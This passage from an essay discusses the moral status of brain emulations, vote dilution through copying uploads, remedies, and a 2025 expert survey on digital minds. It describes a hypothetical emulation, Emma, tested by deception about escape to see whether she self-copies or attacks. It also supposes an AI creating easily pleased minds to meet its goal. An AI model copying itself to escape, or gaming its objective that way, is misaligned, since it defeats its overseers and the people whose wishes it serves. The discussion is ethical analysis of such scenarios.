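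The disagreement between functionalists and their opponents makes the test harder to design. The test "contains no living cells" clears every program. It is a perfect nonperson predicate if minds need living tissue, but if functionalists are right, it permits every atrocity Yudkowsky worried about. Designers who aren't sure which view is correct should therefore clear a program only if it isn't a person under any view they take seriously. That would rule out detailed models of Ada, but it would probably allow the crude models of whole populations that Yudkowsky thought might be enough for some purposes.

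A nonperson predicate also can't serve as the criterion for who is human. The same discussion separates the AI's definition of a sentient being from its definition of the class whose wishes it should extrapolate, and suggests that programmers could specify that class by pointing at people. The predicate should also err toward treating something as a person, and the human criterion toward leaving it out, because deleting a person is a worse mistake than failing to consult one at first.

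### Making an emulation safe

Developers might mistreat emulations for reasons that sound responsible. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma from averaged scans of thousands of volunteers' brains. She isn't an upload, because no one person is her original, but by the end she is conscious and at least as capable as an ordinary adult. The company wants to be sure that she won't turn against humanity, so it does the following:

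- It lets her believe that she has escaped into the real world, and watches whether she copies herself or attacks her enemies.
- When she makes a bad choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again.
- It makes her feel stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it.
- It gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values.
- It creates short-lived copies of her to solve parts of a problem, and resets her to the state of someone just back from a holiday because she works best that way.

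One stage of this takes just under two calendar years but ten million years for Emma, so she runs more than five million times faster than a human. Bradley and Saad argue that doing these things to a human would be grossly wrong, and that Emma's mind gives her a similar claim against such treatment. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such beings, and that developers should wait until they have resolved the ethical problems. They don't recommend releasing Emma untested or claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

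The argument depends on Emma being conscious, which the story stipulates, and anyone who accepts that will find the argument hard to reject. An upload of Ada would start with an ordinary person's values, so it might need less reshaping, but an ordinary person thinking millions of times faster than everyone else would still worry people. Ada could perhaps agree to the tests before her scan. But volunteers in an experiment can normally withdraw, and an upload that kept losing its memory wouldn't remember that it wanted to withdraw.

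Emma's treatment would also corrupt any attempt to consult her. Coherent extrapolated volition relies on people's ability to reflect, and her makers have trained her not to think about what she wants. If her wishes counted, the company would in effect be choosing some of the wishes to extrapolate from.

### Sandberg's precaution

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals, whose moral status is uncertain. Under this principle, researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the animal it copies, and treat it accordingly. A laboratory that emulated a mouse would follow the rules for real mice, including those on pain, even if it did not know whether the emulation could feel pain.

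This rule is sensible when a little extra care prevents a possible cruelty, but it demands much more when the original is human. Emma spent the equivalent of several million years in a confused state before her engineers got her to think coherently. Under Sandberg's rule, each trial along the way would be an experiment on a person with severe brain damage, which no ethics committee would allow. The laboratory also couldn't just switch off a damaged emulation. It might have to look after it or, as Gizmodo's report suggests, store it indefinitely. If trial and error is the only way to build a human emulation, the rule comes close to banning the work. That caution would harm dying people who hoped to be uploaded, and it would be unnecessary if emulations feel nothing.

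The rule also works better for protection than for influence. A mouse emulation would inherit no vote because mice can't vote, but treating each of Ada's copies exactly like her would give every copy a vote.

### Nine thousand copies of Ada

Wrongly including non-persons would divert resources and influence to things that can't benefit from either. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* defines a *super-beneficiary* as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Such beings, if they exist, may have very strong claims to resources, so an AI that mistook an unfeeling program for one could take a great deal from people and give it to the program.

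Copying causes trouble even if every upload really is a person. Suppose an AI gives equal weight to the wishes of 1,000 people, so Ada has a share of 0.1%. She then makes 9,000 uploads of herself. There are now 10,000 individuals, and 9,001 of them are Ada or her copies, with 90.01% of the total. The other 999 people have gone from 99.9% to 9.99%. In general, someone who makes *k* copies in a population of *n* ends up with

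(k + 1) / (n + k)

of the influence. Here 999 copies would already give her a majority.

A thought experiment from an online forum describes an easier version of the trick. A villain learns that an AI will soon consult all humans equally, and he wants a trillion copies of himself. He has storage for only a few hundred, but near-identical files compress very well, so he packs all trillion into an archive. He gives each copy one small experience of its own in case identical copies don't count separately, a question that Kosoy's framework leaves open. Builders could exclude the archive because, like the stored scan in case E, it isn't running, but that would be hard to justify if they include revivable cryonics patients, whose brains aren't running either.

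A selfish person gains only so much by making a trillion copies of himself, because each copy wants to rule the world himself. This rivalry doesn't limit Ada if she wants something impersonal, such as a world run according to her religion, because all her copies want the same thing and none of them cares who gets the credit. Yudkowsky's preference for wishes that agree wouldn't limit her either, since copies agree with one another unusually well.

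Others accept that if most conscious beings are copies of Ada, then what those copies want matters most. This seems right about their suffering, since 9,000 uploads in pain are 9,000 victims, however they came to exist. It is much less plausible that Ada's opinion about how everyone else should live became 9,001 times more important because she bought computers to run copies of herself.

The AI could use the same trick. Moret wants it to consult all sentient beings, including any with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because those outside the extrapolation base must otherwise rely on the goodwill of those inside. But an AI told to satisfy whoever will exist after it acts could fill the world with digital minds that are very easy to please. Moret therefore proposes that at each moment the AI should serve only those who exist at that moment. They would decide whether to create new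 minds, knowing that the new minds would then have a say. This removes the AI's reason to create easily pleased minds, but Ada still has a reason to make copies, because any she makes before the AI starts will already be among those it serves.

### Three remedies

The AI could fix the base at a date and consult only people who existed on that day. If the date is before the first upload, Ada's copies get nothing and her share stays at 0.1%. This suits anyone who thinks of the base as the parties to an agreement, but it excludes later children as well as later copies. If the builders announce a future date, people will have a reason to copy themselves before then. A past date is safer but hard to justify, because populations have always grown at different rates, and someone could ask why the base should reflect families that grew before 2026 but not those that grew afterwards. If Ada dies after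 the date, the AI also has to decide whether any of her 9,000 uploads inherits her place, which again raises the question of who counts as the same individual.

**Each original could get one share to divide with their copies.** Ada and her copies would each hold 1/9,001 of a share, again 0.1% in total. This seems fair on the day of copying, when they all think alike. Fifty years later, one copy may be a monk and another may be suing Ada, yet each would still count for about a nine-thousandth as much as a neighbour. A child of Ada's would get a whole share, so people who wanted influence would switch to making minds that weren't copies of anyone. It's also unclear whose share Emma would draw on, since thousands of people contributed to her.

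Theft is a worse problem. Gizmodo's report mentions bootleg copies of digital minds. A thief who stole Ada's scan, made 9,000 copies and edited them to obey him would control nearly all of her share of the vote, though she had done nothing. If he did the same with everyone's scans, he could control almost the whole vote.

Some people would instead give less weight to minds that resemble one another, whatever their origin. This would limit the influence of unauthorized copies, unless the thief made them too different from one another. But ordinary people with common opinions also resemble one another, so they would lose influence to people with eccentric ones.

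The AI could separate protection from influence by protecting every upload from deletion and cruelty while giving votes only to the original 1,000 people. This avoids the worst consequences of both mistakes, but protecting uploads takes computing power. Suppose the community has 20,000 units of it a year, guarantees one unit to each individual and votes on the rest. Ada's 9,000 copies would reduce the amount people vote on from 19,000 units to 10,000, so she would have redirected 9,000 units without asking anyone. The community could require her to pay for her copies, as parents support their children, but she might run out of money while the copies still needed electricity.

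The uploads would also depend on other people to decide what protection covers, such as whether it includes running at normal speed. If the arrangement became permanent, it would create a class of persons who could never vote on the rules they lived under. As a temporary measure it still looks better than the other two, because voters can give uploads the vote later, but they can't restore an upload erased without a backup or easily take control back from 9,001 Adas.

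### What experts expected in 2025

Estimates of how soon any of this will matter are largely guesswork. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 for probabilities and reasons about digital minds. Eighteen did research on digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, 7 were professional forecasters, and 4 claimed no specific expertise. They defined a "digital mind" as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with at least roughly a typical human's capacity to be benefited or harmed.

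The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median probability of one existing was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Participants were more confident that brain simulations could have experiences than that machine-learning systems could, but they didn't expect brain simulations to come first:

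| Type of system | Could have experiences in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine-learning system | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as brain-like hardware | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind will ever exist | | 20% |

These are medians, so the last column needn't add up to 100%. If the participants are right about the order, societies will probably make their first rules about digital minds with chatbots and their successors in mind, as American state legislators have already begun to do, and uploads will then be subject to those rules.

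Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds likely or important. The differences between groups suggest this affects the results. The median estimate for 2040 was about 50% for both digital-minds researchers and AI experts, 35% for the philosophers and other academics, and 15% for the forecasters, though seven forecasters are too few to prove much.

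Participants also estimated how fast the population of digital minds would grow if the first were a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answer was that within five years digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans, and within ten years as much as a trillion. A few people expected this to take centuries or never to happen. One participant wrote that brain simulations might spread more slowly. Most participants expected a sizeable number of digital minds to claim to have experiences or ask for rights. They thought the public might come to support basic protection from harm within a decade, but that support for full civil rights would remain limited.

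All these population estimates depend on how one counts minds. Caviola and Saad considered giving participants a rule for telling one digital mind from two, but they struggled to find a suitable rule and didn't include one.
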